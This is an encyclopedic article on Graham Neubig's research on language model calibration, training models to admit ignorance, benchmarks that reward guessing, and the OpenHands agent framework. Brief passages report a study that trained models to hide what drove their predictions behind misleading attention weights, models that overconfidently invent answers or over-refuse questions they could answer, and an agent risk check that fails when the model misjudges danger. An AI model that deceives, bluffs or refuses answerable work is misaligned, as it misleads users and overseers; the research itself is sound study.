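# Graham Neubig on language model calibration, honesty and open AI agents

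## Background and the 2021 study of language model confidence

Graham Neubig is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing at Carnegie Mellon University's Language Technologies Institute in Pittsburgh, where he is an associate professor. He is also co-founder and chief scientist of OpenHands, also called All Hands AI, which builds open-source software agents. Part of his research examines how far people can trust language models, programs that generate text using the probabilities they assign to it.

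Neubig earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in 2005 and a master's from Kyoto University in 2010, according to ExpertFile's profile *Graham Neubig*. His doctorate also came from Kyoto, where examiners passed him after an oral examination on 22 February 2012, although some accounts place it at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. His thesis, *Unsupervised Learning of Lexical Information for Language Processing Systems*, starts from the fact that Japanese and some other languages are written without spaces between words, so a translation system needs another way to find its units. Neubig's methods learned the units from raw text or speech. One method matched the accuracy of conventional translation while using at most a fifth as many phrases.

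Neubig then moved to Nara. NII's *Neubig Graham*, his entry in a Japanese database of research grants, lists him as an assistant professor there from 2012 to 2017, leading projects on machine translation. By 2019 he was an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon. He had become an associate professor by June 2021, when he was named a finalist for the Blavatnik National Awards for Young Scientists. "I want to allow people to speak to computers in their own language," he told Aupperlee (2021), in *Neubig Named Finalist for Blavatnik National Awards for Young Scientists*. The research funder Schmidt Sciences, in *Graham Neubig*, now lists him under its programme on the science of trustworthy AI.

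In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020), Pruthi, Gupta, Neubig and colleagues examined attention weights, the numbers inside a neural network that many researchers interpret as showing which words influenced a prediction. The team trained models to put very little weight on words such as gendered pronouns while still relying on them, and the manipulated weights misled people in a user study.

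### How the 2021 study measured confidence

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the probabilities that language models attach to their answers match how often the answers are right. Zhengbao Jiang and Neubig wrote the paper with Jun Araki and Haibo Ding of Bosch Research, and a journal published it in 2021. The four researchers had in mind uses such as healthcare and finance, where a wrong answer can do serious harm.

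A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on everything before it. To score a candidate answer $Y$ to a question $X$, the researchers multiplied the probabilities of the answer's tokens:

$$P_{LM}(Y \mid X)=\prod_{i=1}^{|Y|}P_{LM}(y_i \mid X, y_{<i})$$

This product is a poor measure of confidence by itself, because the model also spreads probability over every other string it could have written. So they divided it by the total for all the candidates $\mathcal{I}(X)$ that belong to the question:

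$$P_N(Y \mid X)=\frac{P_{LM}(Y \mid X)}{\sum_{Y' \in \mathcal{I}(X)}P_{LM}(Y' \mid X)}$$

Suppose four options have raw probabilities of 0.030, 0.010, 0.005 and 0.005. They add up to 0.050, so the first option has a normalised probability of 0.030/0.050, or 0.60. The model's answer is the option with the highest normalised probability, and that probability is the model's confidence in the answer.

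Multiple-choice questions list their candidate answers. In extractive questions, any span of words in a passage could be the answer, so there are too many candidates to score. Jiang and colleagues took the ten most probable first tokens that occur in the passage, scored the spans that begin with them, and kept the best five.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy: of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort $n$ answers into $M$ groups $B_1, \ldots, B_M$ by confidence, take the gap between average accuracy and average confidence in each group, and average the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups:

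$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For example, a model might give 100 answers. Sixty have an average confidence of 0.95 and 70% of them are right, a gap of 0.25. The other forty have an average confidence of 0.55 and half of them are right, a gap of 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE), which would be zero for a perfect score, is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.17.

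The experiments mainly tested UnifiedQA, a version of Google's T5 model trained further on many sets of questions in a single format. It was among the most accurate question-answering systems at the time, and it beat the far larger GPT-3 on the hardest test set. But it was badly calibrated, with most of its confidence values close to 0 or 1. One question asked which process produces oxygen and sugar: cell division, digestion, photosynthesis or respiration. Rounded to two decimal places, the model gave respiration a probability of 1.00 and photosynthesis 0.00. After fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) to improve calibration, it gave photosynthesis 0.83 and respiration 0.14. This example makes the method look somewhat better than it was, because the fine-tuning also corrected the answer. Over whole test sets, accuracy stayed about the same.

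### The remedies and their results

Jiang and colleagues tried two kinds of fine-tuning, both of which make the model compare the candidates with one another. The softmax version minimises the negative logarithm of the correct answer's share of the total, so that it trains the normalised probability directly. The margin version works on the log probabilities $s$ and penalises the model whenever a wrong candidate $Y'$ comes within a set distance $\tau$ of the right one:

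$$L(X,Y)=\sum_{Y' \neq Y}\max\bigl(0,\;\tau+s(Y')-s(Y)\bigr)$$

Other methods adjust the model's confidence afterwards without changing the model. Temperature scaling divides every candidate's log probability by one number, the temperature, before normalising. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. For example, a temperature of 2 turns a split of 0.90 and 0.10 between two candidates into 0.75 and 0.25. Accuracy doesn't change because the candidates stay in the same order. The researchers also trained decision trees to predict whether an answer is correct, using the raw confidence, the spread of probability over the candidates, how unlikely the question is under the model, and the lengths of the question and answer.

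Two further remedies use a language model's sensitivity to wording. For a question about a character who had practised for months for a driving test, the model gave the correct option, "devoted", a probability of 0.04, but gave "dedicated" 0.94. Jiang and colleagues therefore paraphrased each candidate answer by translating it into German and back, then added up the probabilities of the different versions. They also tried retrieval, adding the first three sentences of the most relevant Wikipedia article to the question.

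They fitted the remedies on one group of question sets and tested them on another. The table gives the main results for the version of UnifiedQA with 3 billion parameters, which are the numbers that a model adjusts during training. "All combined" means temperature scaling, paraphrasing and retrieval together. The last two rows build on margin fine-tuning in the multiple-choice columns and on the unchanged model in the extractive column.

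| Version of the model | Multiple choice: accuracy / ECE | Harder multiple choice: accuracy / ECE | Extractive: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.769 / 0.095 | 0.437 / 0.222 | 0.401 / 0.114 |
| Margin fine-tuning | 0.769 / 0.057 | 0.431 / 0.144 | 0.391 / 0.112 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.769 / 0.049 | 0.431 / 0.075 | 0.401 / 0.107 |
| All combined | 0.748 / 0.044 | 0.431 / 0.079 | 0.398 / 0.104 |

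The full combination more than halved the calibration error on multiple-choice questions, but accuracy fell by two points. Retrieval seems responsible for the drop, since adding it alone lowered accuracy from 0.769 to 0.744. Margin fine-tuning with a single fitted temperature achieved most of the improvement without lowering accuracy, and did slightly better than the full combination on the harder set. Calibration hardly improved on extractive questions. Jiang and colleagues suspected that machine-selected candidates are harder to calibrate than human-written options.

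Calibration also improved with model size. The 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA started with an accuracy of 0.816 and an ECE of 0.067, and the combination lowered its ECE to 0.032 with accuracy at 0.807. On the harder set, ECE fell from 0.175 to 0.085. By contrast, earlier work on image classifiers had found that larger networks were worse calibrated than small ones.

The researchers fitted a temperature of 1.35 on the first group of question sets, but it overcorrected on the test sets, making high confidence too low and low confidence too high. When they fitted it on the test sets themselves, they got 1.13 and almost perfect calibration. In real use, someone who deploys a model rarely has labelled answers to the questions users will ask, so they usually cannot fit the temperature this way.

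The method also needs a list of candidate answers in advance, which chatbot users do not supply. Jiang and colleagues considered free-form questions but left them out because a correct answer can be worded in many ways and they had no reliable way to grade it.

Their ECE figures are also hard to compare with those in other papers, because they counted every candidate answer and many researchers count only the one the model chose. The difference can be large. For example, if a model gives its chosen answer 0.97 and each of three other options 0.01, and is right 70% of the time, its ECE is 0.27 when only chosen answers are counted but 0.135 when all four options are. The second figure is lower because the three low-confidence options, each right 10% of the time, reduce the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

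### Larger models, and the effect of later training

Within two years, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reported better calibration in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which tested models from the AI company Anthropic with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, and calibration improved with size and with a few worked examples in the prompt. It also depended heavily on format. Both teams showed the model its lettered options, but Jiang and colleagues scored the wording of each answer, while Kadavath and colleagues scored only the letter. Scoring the letter avoids the problem with synonyms such as "devoted" and "dedicated". The scoring probably caused part of the poor calibration in the earlier study.

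Kadavath and colleagues also found that replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration in this format, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. They trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether their answers would be correct. These predictions were well calibrated on the kind of trivia used in training but often poor on other tasks. Jiang and colleagues had much the same problem with their temperature.

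Most people now use models that were trained further after learning to predict text. Kadavath and colleagues briefly studied one form of this training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for responses that people prefer. The resulting models looked badly overconfident, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests.

Newer measurements confirm that instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, worsens calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open-weight models before and after this training. On MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions from 57 subjects, tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131. The chat format added another 0.027 to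 ECE. The effect varied a lot between models. ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smallest Gemma 3. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues counted all the answer options, as the 2021 study did, so their figures are more comparable with that study's than most.

The likely cause is that text prediction rewards a model for matching its probabilities to real frequencies, while preference training does not. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated, while the version that also had preference training was significantly miscalibrated. The tests measured calibration over the meaning of answers, regardless of wording, which is a step towards the free-form case. Base models were well calibrated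 there too, except on mathematics when they reasoned before answering.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the standard way to train reasoning models, has a related flaw. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer, and subtracted the squared distance between $q$ and the outcome (the Brier score):

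$$R=c-(q-c)^2,\qquad c=1\text{ if the answer is right, }0\text{ if wrong}$$

If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest at $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the reward also favors the answer most likely to be right over one that is certain to be wrong and honestly reported as such. In a test on HotpotQA, where answers require combining facts from several passages, the ordinary reward gave 63.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.37, while the new reward gave 62.1% and 0.03. On six other kinds of question, ordinary training raised the ECE from the base model's 0.40 to 0.46, while the new reward lowered it to 0.21. That is still a large error, and it again appears on unfamiliar questions.

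*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares a range of rewards and reports that rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfident models. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), further fine-tuning on examples restored calibration that reinforcement learning had degraded. The damage to calibration therefore seems to result from common training choices, and developers could undo much of it.

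### Confidence stated in words

Users of a chat assistant see the text the model writes, not its token probabilities. That text may include a statement such as "I am 80% sure", which can differ from the confidence implied by the token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that any evaluation should make clear which signal it tests.

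Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, ran a preregistered study of eleven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and found that they were overconfident on average, with a stated confidence of 88% but only 79% of answers correct. The models were overconfident on hard logic questions and underconfident on easy science questions, a pattern psychologists have long known in people. One test gave a person's sex and an age they had already reached, then asked the models to guess the person's age at death and estimate the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. In the hardest version, the models' average estimate was 34.2%, while the true figure, from life tables, was 9.6%. On this test, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037 for reasoning models and 0.150 for ordinary chat models.

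A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answer as the model's own rather than the user's, the model expressed more confidence in it, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on how they asked. Presenting the answer as the user's is therefore a simple way to reduce overconfidence.

The best recent models do fairly well on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and computed Brier scores, where lower is better. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random baseline, and the worst,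 Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. A Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so part of the best models' advantage comes from knowing more answers.

Models' stated confidence becomes much less reliable on problems at the limit of their abilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. After they removed flawed or already solved entries, 87 remained. The model's average estimate was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513. Because the model chose only problems it thought it had a good chance of solving, the list probably over-represents cases where its estimate was too optimistic. The study also did not test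 estimates below one half.

The estimates were still informative, since a solved problem had a higher estimate than an unsolved one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or above and five of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably use such estimates to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many attempts will succeed. ECE alone would not show that the estimates are useful for ranking problems. A model can also have a perfect ECE when its estimates are useless for ranking. For example, a model that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time has a perfect ECE, but its confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

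Developers seldom publish figures of either kind. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them, although OpenAI had published some for GPT-4. They argue that most benchmarks already provide the data needed to calculate calibration, namely a confidence value for each answer and whether it is correct. Free-form answers, which Jiang and colleagues set aside, remain an exception because researchers have not agreed on how to define confidence or correctness for a long answer.

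## The 2023 proposal to train models to say "I don't know"

When a model gives a confidence value, the user still has to decide whether to rely on the answer. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) proposed training the model to answer the questions it can and decline the rest. Neubig is the fourth of the paper's five authors, after Yuqing Yang, Ethan Chern and Xipeng Qiu. The fifth, Pengfei Liu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is the corresponding author, so the proposal is the group's rather than Neubig's in particular.

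Alignment here means training a model to follow human values and intentions. Researchers often sum up its aims as "helpful, harmless, honest". Yang and colleagues argued that honesty had received too little attention.

### What counts as honesty

This definition of honesty comes from the *Analects* of Confucius, where wisdom is to say "I know" when you know and "I don't know" when you don't. An honest model answers what it knows and admits what it doesn't. Truthfulness, by contrast, requires statements to match the world. If a model had learned from its training text that Abraham Lincoln was the first president of the United States, "Lincoln" would be an honest but false answer. Good calibration doesn't guarantee honesty either, because researchers also measure it against the facts. A model lies when it deliberately says something other than what it has learned, in order to achieve a goal.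 Yang and colleagues include calibrated confidence and not lying in a broader sense of honesty, but their experiments deal only with admitting ignorance.

To train for this, the researchers needed to determine what a model knows, which nobody can observe directly. Developers rarely disclose all their training data, and a model doesn't retain everything in it. A model may also answer one wording of a question correctly and fail on another. The researchers therefore measured how often the model gave the right answer. They asked it each training question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and called the share of correct responses the expected accuracy.

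### The three scores

The scores compare a model's responses before and after honesty training. Each response is right (R), wrong (W) or declines to answer (D). $N_{WD}$ is the number of questions that the original model answered wrongly and the trained model declined, and the other symbols follow the same pattern.

Prudence measures how often the trained model declines questions that the original model did not answer correctly. It leaves out those that the trained model now gets right:

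$$S_{\text{prudence}}=\frac{N_{WD}+N_{DD}}{N_{WD}+N_{DD}+N_{WW}+N_{DW}}$$

Over-conservativeness is the share of refusals among the questions that the original model answered correctly:

$$S_{\text{over}}=\frac{N_{RD}}{N_{RR}+N_{RW}+N_{RD}}$$

The honesty score gives the two equal weight:

$$S_{\text{honesty}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(S_{\text{prudence}}+(1-S_{\text{over}})\bigr)$$

The best model in the main experiment had a prudence of 67.72% and an over-conservativeness of 15.89%. Its honesty score is the average of 67.72% and 84.11% (100% minus its over-conservativeness), or 75.91%. A model that never declines scores 0% on both prudence and over-conservativeness, and one that always declines scores 100% on both, so each gets an honesty score of 50%. Declining at random gives about the same score. An honesty score of 60% is therefore only modestly better than that of a model that doesn't distinguish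 between questions it can and can't answer.

### Training methods and results

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in three of ten attempts. The Absolute method treats a question as known if the expected accuracy is at least 0.1, so it trains the model on one of the correct responses. If all ten attempts had failed, the training example would have been a fixed apology for not being able to answer. The Confidence method uses the same rule but adds a statement of certainty to the correct response, either as a number, here about 30%, or as a phrase ranging from "I'm really not sure about this" to "I'm absolutely certain". The Multisample method turns all ten attempts into training examples, replacing each of the seven wrong answers with the apology, which makes the training set ten times as large.

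Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA2-Chat-13B, a 13-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, on 8,000 questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA. The model could already answer about half of them. The researchers compared this training with a prompt that merely permitted the model to decline, and with ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers to the same 8,000 questions. The table shows results on 9,960 other TriviaQA questions. Its last column gives the refusal rate on 1,000 questions whose answers the model could not know, each asking who wrote a particular scientific paper from 2023. All figures are percentages.

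| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Accuracy | Refusals on unknowable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 50.00 | 73.71 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 0 | 0 | 50.00 | 71.47 | 0 |
| Prompt alone | 33.77 | 12.50 | 60.64 | 64.70 | 28.90 |
| Absolute | 47.70 | 9.94 | 68.88 | 71.30 | 34.20 |
| Confidence (number) | 61.11 | 12.38 | 74.37 | 69.80 | 87.30 |
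| Confidence (phrase) | 58.91 | 10.68 | 74.12 | 73.34 | 79.90 |
| Multisample | 67.72 | 15.89 | 75.91 | 68.88 | 86.20 |

Multisample achieved the highest honesty score, but its accuracy fell by almost five points. Its scores imply that at least two in five of its refusals on TriviaQA were for questions the original model had answered correctly. Confidence with phrases seems better for most uses, since its honesty score was less than two points lower and it kept nearly all of the original accuracy.

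The high refusal rates on unknowable questions suggest that the models learned more than a habit specific to TriviaQA. But those questions all have the same form, so a model could also do well by declining most questions about who wrote a paper. The researchers detected refusals by searching for set phrases such as "I apologize" and "not familiar with". Their list does not include "I don't know", so the search could miss refusals that are worded differently. That would affect the measured refusal rate of the original model more than the rates of the models trained on the fixed apology.

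Training a model on answers it did not know made it less accurate on questions it could already answer. Yang and colleagues had the original model write simple questions on 22 topics and kept 1,000 that it answered correctly. Fine-tuning on reference answers lowered accuracy on these from 100% to 87.7%, while the honesty-trained models stayed at about 96%. Roughly a quarter of the reference answers were ones the model could hardly have known, and the researchers suspect that such training teaches a model to make things up. Accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU also fell, from 49.28% to 43.37%, when they added 284 of its questions with reference answers to the training data.

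On MMLU, models trained on TriviaQA with the honesty methods rarely declined to answer when they could pick from four options, and Multisample's prudence was only 9.53. Adding the 284 questions raised it to 78.95, but over-conservativeness rose from 4.15 to 44.61 and accuracy dropped from 49.90% to 33.73%.

The training had little effect on other tasks. GPT-4 rated, from 1 to 10, responses to 1,320 requests for summaries, creative writing, code and similar help. The average was 8.62 for the original model, 8.61 for Confidence with phrases and 8.56 for Multisample. Ratings for code fell further, from 6.11 to about 5.7 under both methods, although a second automated judge found no consistent drop.

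### Objections and the authors' replies

A model that gives a wrong answer may have learned a falsehood rather than invented the answer. In the paper's terms, training it to say "I don't know" would then make it less honest. Yang and colleagues reply that when a widely used model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it has more likely invented the answer than learned a false one. One of their examples supports this. When they asked which conductor had married one of the subjects of the film *Hilary and Jackie*, the original model named Simon Rattle, Neville Marriner and Colin Davis in different attempts. The correct answer is Daniel Barenboim. A model that had learned a falsehood would probably have given the same name each time. But the training methods count only correct answers, not whether the wrong ones agree, so they treat learned falsehoods and invented answers alike.

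The scores also depend on the starting model, because its answers determine which questions count as known. With Confidence (phrase), the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 scored 72.31 for honesty and the 70-billion-parameter version 71.27, although the smaller model answered 68% of questions correctly and the larger one 83%. The scores therefore cannot be used to rank the two models. The authors intended them to track successive versions of one model. They also do not penalise a trained model for getting wrong what it used to get right, because they regard that as forgetting, not dishonesty. They report accuracy separately to show this forgetting.

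The study assumes that models do not deliberately deceive. Yang and colleagues argue that current models generally do not give wrong answers when they know the right ones, unless special prompts, training or circumstances lead them to. If a model did hide what it knew, the method would label the question as unknown, so the honesty score is best read as a measure of whether a model admits ignorance. They expected lying to need attention "in the near future" as models became more capable.

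A system with low confidence can also look for evidence instead of declining to answer. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), with Neubig as last author, introduced FLARE, a method that drafts the next sentence of an answer and checks the probability of each token. If any falls below a threshold, FLARE uses the draft to search for documents, leaving out the doubtful words or turning them into a question, and then rewrites the sentence. On questions that require combining facts from two Wikipedia articles, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave exactly the right answer 28.2% of the time without a search, 39.4% with one search at the start and 51.0% with FLARE. On a set of yes/no questions, accuracy fell when FLARE searched for more than half of the sentences. FLARE brought no significant gain on two other tasks, one with short conversational replies and one with open-ended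 questions. It also treats low probability as a sign of missing knowledge, which is less reliable in models whose later training has worsened their calibration.

### Tests that reward guessing

Neither searching nor honesty training changes how developers usually score models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring helps to explain why models still produce hallucinations (plausible falsehoods). Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. The tenth may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains errors. For example, a ranking by accuracy would place Multisample below the original model, which never admits ignorance.

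Models would still need to abstain even with better training data. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained only to predict text will invent facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

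Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p>t$. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.2 points on average, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. Unlike the method of Yang and colleagues, which fixes the model's caution during training, this lets whoever sets the question decide how cautious the model should be.

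*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, adds an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions, either directly or with a safeguard that generated two answers and abstained if the model judged them inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer comparing accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty for wrong answers, including zero. With no penalty, the model used the two answers to choose the better one instead of abstaining.

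Told the rule, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, worse than if they had answered nothing. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) applies the idea to training by adding a sentence to each prompt that indicates how much reward the model will get for abstaining.

### Abstention in models since 2025

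Some developers have made large gains on factual questions. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and does not penalise refusals. The best models scored only slightly above zero when the test launched in November 2025 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 54, even though the firm had since removed questions that had become too easy.

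In the same results, ranking models by accuracy alone hides large differences in how often they answer wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 means it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures imply about 59% right and only 5% wrong, so it was much better at declining questions it could not answer correctly.

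Models also differ widely in how often they invent answers about things that do not exist. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test in which 57 models had to classify microbes with invented species names but could answer "NA" if they did not know the species. The models answered "NA" in 66% of cases, but the rate of invented answers ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for the smallest Llama 3.2 model tested. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that a model's behaviour on invented concepts is a good guide to its behaviour on rare real ones, so such tests have some practical value.

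A question may also have no answer, for example because it rests on a false premise or omits something essential. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) shows that detecting such questions requires a different signal from detecting a probable mistake, so a threshold on the model's confidence in its answer cannot detect both. Yang and colleagues trained on TriviaQA questions, which have answers, so their training addressed only missing knowledge. On AbstentionBench, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, even strong reasoning models often answer when they should abstain, according to *EARS* (2026). *PhantomBench* cites a finding from the same benchmark that fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse.

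Models have similar difficulties with images. *MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on 12,158 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying pictures. The models declined to answer 21.3% of them on average, ranging from 7.4% to 55.3%. The average probably exaggerates the weakness, because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer. About a third of the questions were also subjective or philosophical, and a thoughtful reply to those may serve a user better than a refusal. The model that declined most often had the lowest ratings for helpfulness and for the reasons it gave, so a high refusal rate alone is a poor measure of honesty.

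Larger models are not reliably better at abstaining. Zhu and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.46) between model size and refusal rate. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. The model matched or beat much larger models that had not had this training.

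## Coding and web agents and how they were tested, 2023 to 2026

An agent is a language model that takes actions with tools in a loop, seeing the result of each one, until it judges the task finished. Unlike a chat assistant, which only produces text, an agent can act on its mistakes, for example by deleting a file. Since 2023, Neubig and his colleagues have built such agents and written several of the tests used to measure them.

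### How an OpenHands agent works

OpenHands is an agent framework, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and workspace. It began as OpenDevin, an open-source project inspired by Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition. *OpenHands* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), with Neubig as last author, described the original design. The framework keeps a chronological record of the user's messages, the agent's actions and their results. At every step it sends this record to the language model, which replies with the next action. The framework then carries out the action and adds the result to the record. To fix a bug, an agent might run the project's tests, read the error message, edit a file and run the tests again.

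In this design, every action took place in a sandbox, an isolated Linux system with a command line, a Python interpreter and a web browser. The agent could access the folder the user shared, but not the rest of the user's computer.

Many frameworks give the model a list of tools, which it requests one at a time. OpenHands instead let the model write and run programs. Neubig explained the difference in a December 2024 talk, which Latent Space published as *2024 in Agents* (2024). Suppose a user asks whether a smartphone is cheapest in the United States, Japan, Germany or India. An agent that calls tools one by one has to look up the rates for each country, then do the same for every other part of the calculation, which takes about 30 calls. An agent that can write code writes one program that covers all four countries and returns the answer. If the program fails, the agent reads the error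 and fixes the code.

The idea of having agents act by writing code came from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*. Neubig was not an author, but the paper had the same lead author, Xingyao Wang. It compared this method, called CodeAct, with tool requests in plain text and in JSON, a structured data format. On 82 tasks that usually need several tools, code gave the highest success rate for 12 of 17 models. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON, and it needed about two fewer turns per task with code. On tasks that needed only one tool call, the same model did better with JSON. Strong models therefore seem to benefit more from using loops and stored results than from familiarity with code. Weak models gained little, and no open-weight model solved more than 16% of the 82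 tasks in any format.

OpenHands has since changed some of these choices. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a rebuilt version in which the model submits each action as a JSON tool call and the software checks the call's format before running it. One of the tools is a command line, so the model can still write a program when that is easier.

The sandbox also became optional, and by default the agent now runs directly on the user's machine. The old version ran the agent and its sandbox as separate processes, so the session could be corrupted if one crashed while the other continued. This separation also made it awkward to work with local files and passwords. To limit the danger of running without a sandbox, the new version can rate each action as low, medium, high or unknown risk and wait for the user's approval before a risky one. In the built-in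 version of this check, the language model supplies the rating, so the safeguard is weakest when the model fails to recognise that an action is dangerous.

The two versions served users side by side for 15 days. Errors caused by the software itself fell from 78 to 30 per 1,000 conversations. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub, both versions solved 68.0% with Claude Sonnet 4. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the score rose from 64.6% to 72.8%, which the developers attribute to the new version's support for longer reasoning.

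### Tests of web and office work

For *WebArena* (2023), Zhou, Xu and colleagues built working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a shop's management system, and wrote 812 tasks for them. In one task, the agent must plan a route around Pittsburgh's art museums and add it to a file in a code repository. The scoring checks the outcome, such as the contents of that file, so the agent can reach the goal in any way. The best agent, using GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, and people completed 78.24%. A year later OpenHands reached 15.5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In his December 2024 talk Neubig nevertheless called WebArena "already too easy", because its tasks take a person only about two minutes. *WebATLAS* (2025) notes that many of WebArena's tasks cannot be done, and uses a checked subset of 165 instead.

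Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) built *TheAgentCompany* in response to the demand for longer and more varied tasks. It simulates a small software company with its own sites for code, documents, project management and chat. The 175 tasks cover areas such as programming, finance, human resources and administration. For some of them, the agent must get information from colleagues played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each with a name, a role and responsibilities. The researchers used a US government database of occupations to help choose the kinds of work, and twenty people spent about 3,000 hours building the tasks.

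Each task has checkpoints worth a number of points. Simple programs check most of them, for example by testing whether a server is running, while a language model grades less structured work. The score for a task is

$$S_{\text{partial}}=0.5\cdot\frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}}+0.5\cdot S_{\text{full}},$$

where $S_{\text{full}}$ is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns six of eight points therefore scores 0.375, and one that earns all eight scores 1.

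With an OpenHands version from late 2024, the best model completed 24.0% of the tasks and scored 34.4% with partial credit. In later runs with a newer version, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3% and scored 39.3%. Both the model and the framework had changed, so the gain cannot be credited to the model alone. The later figures imply that the agent earned about a quarter of the available points on the tasks it failed, so most failures were not near misses. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 27 steps and cost $4.20 per task on average. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.60 per task but completed 11.4%, and sometimes got stuck in loops.

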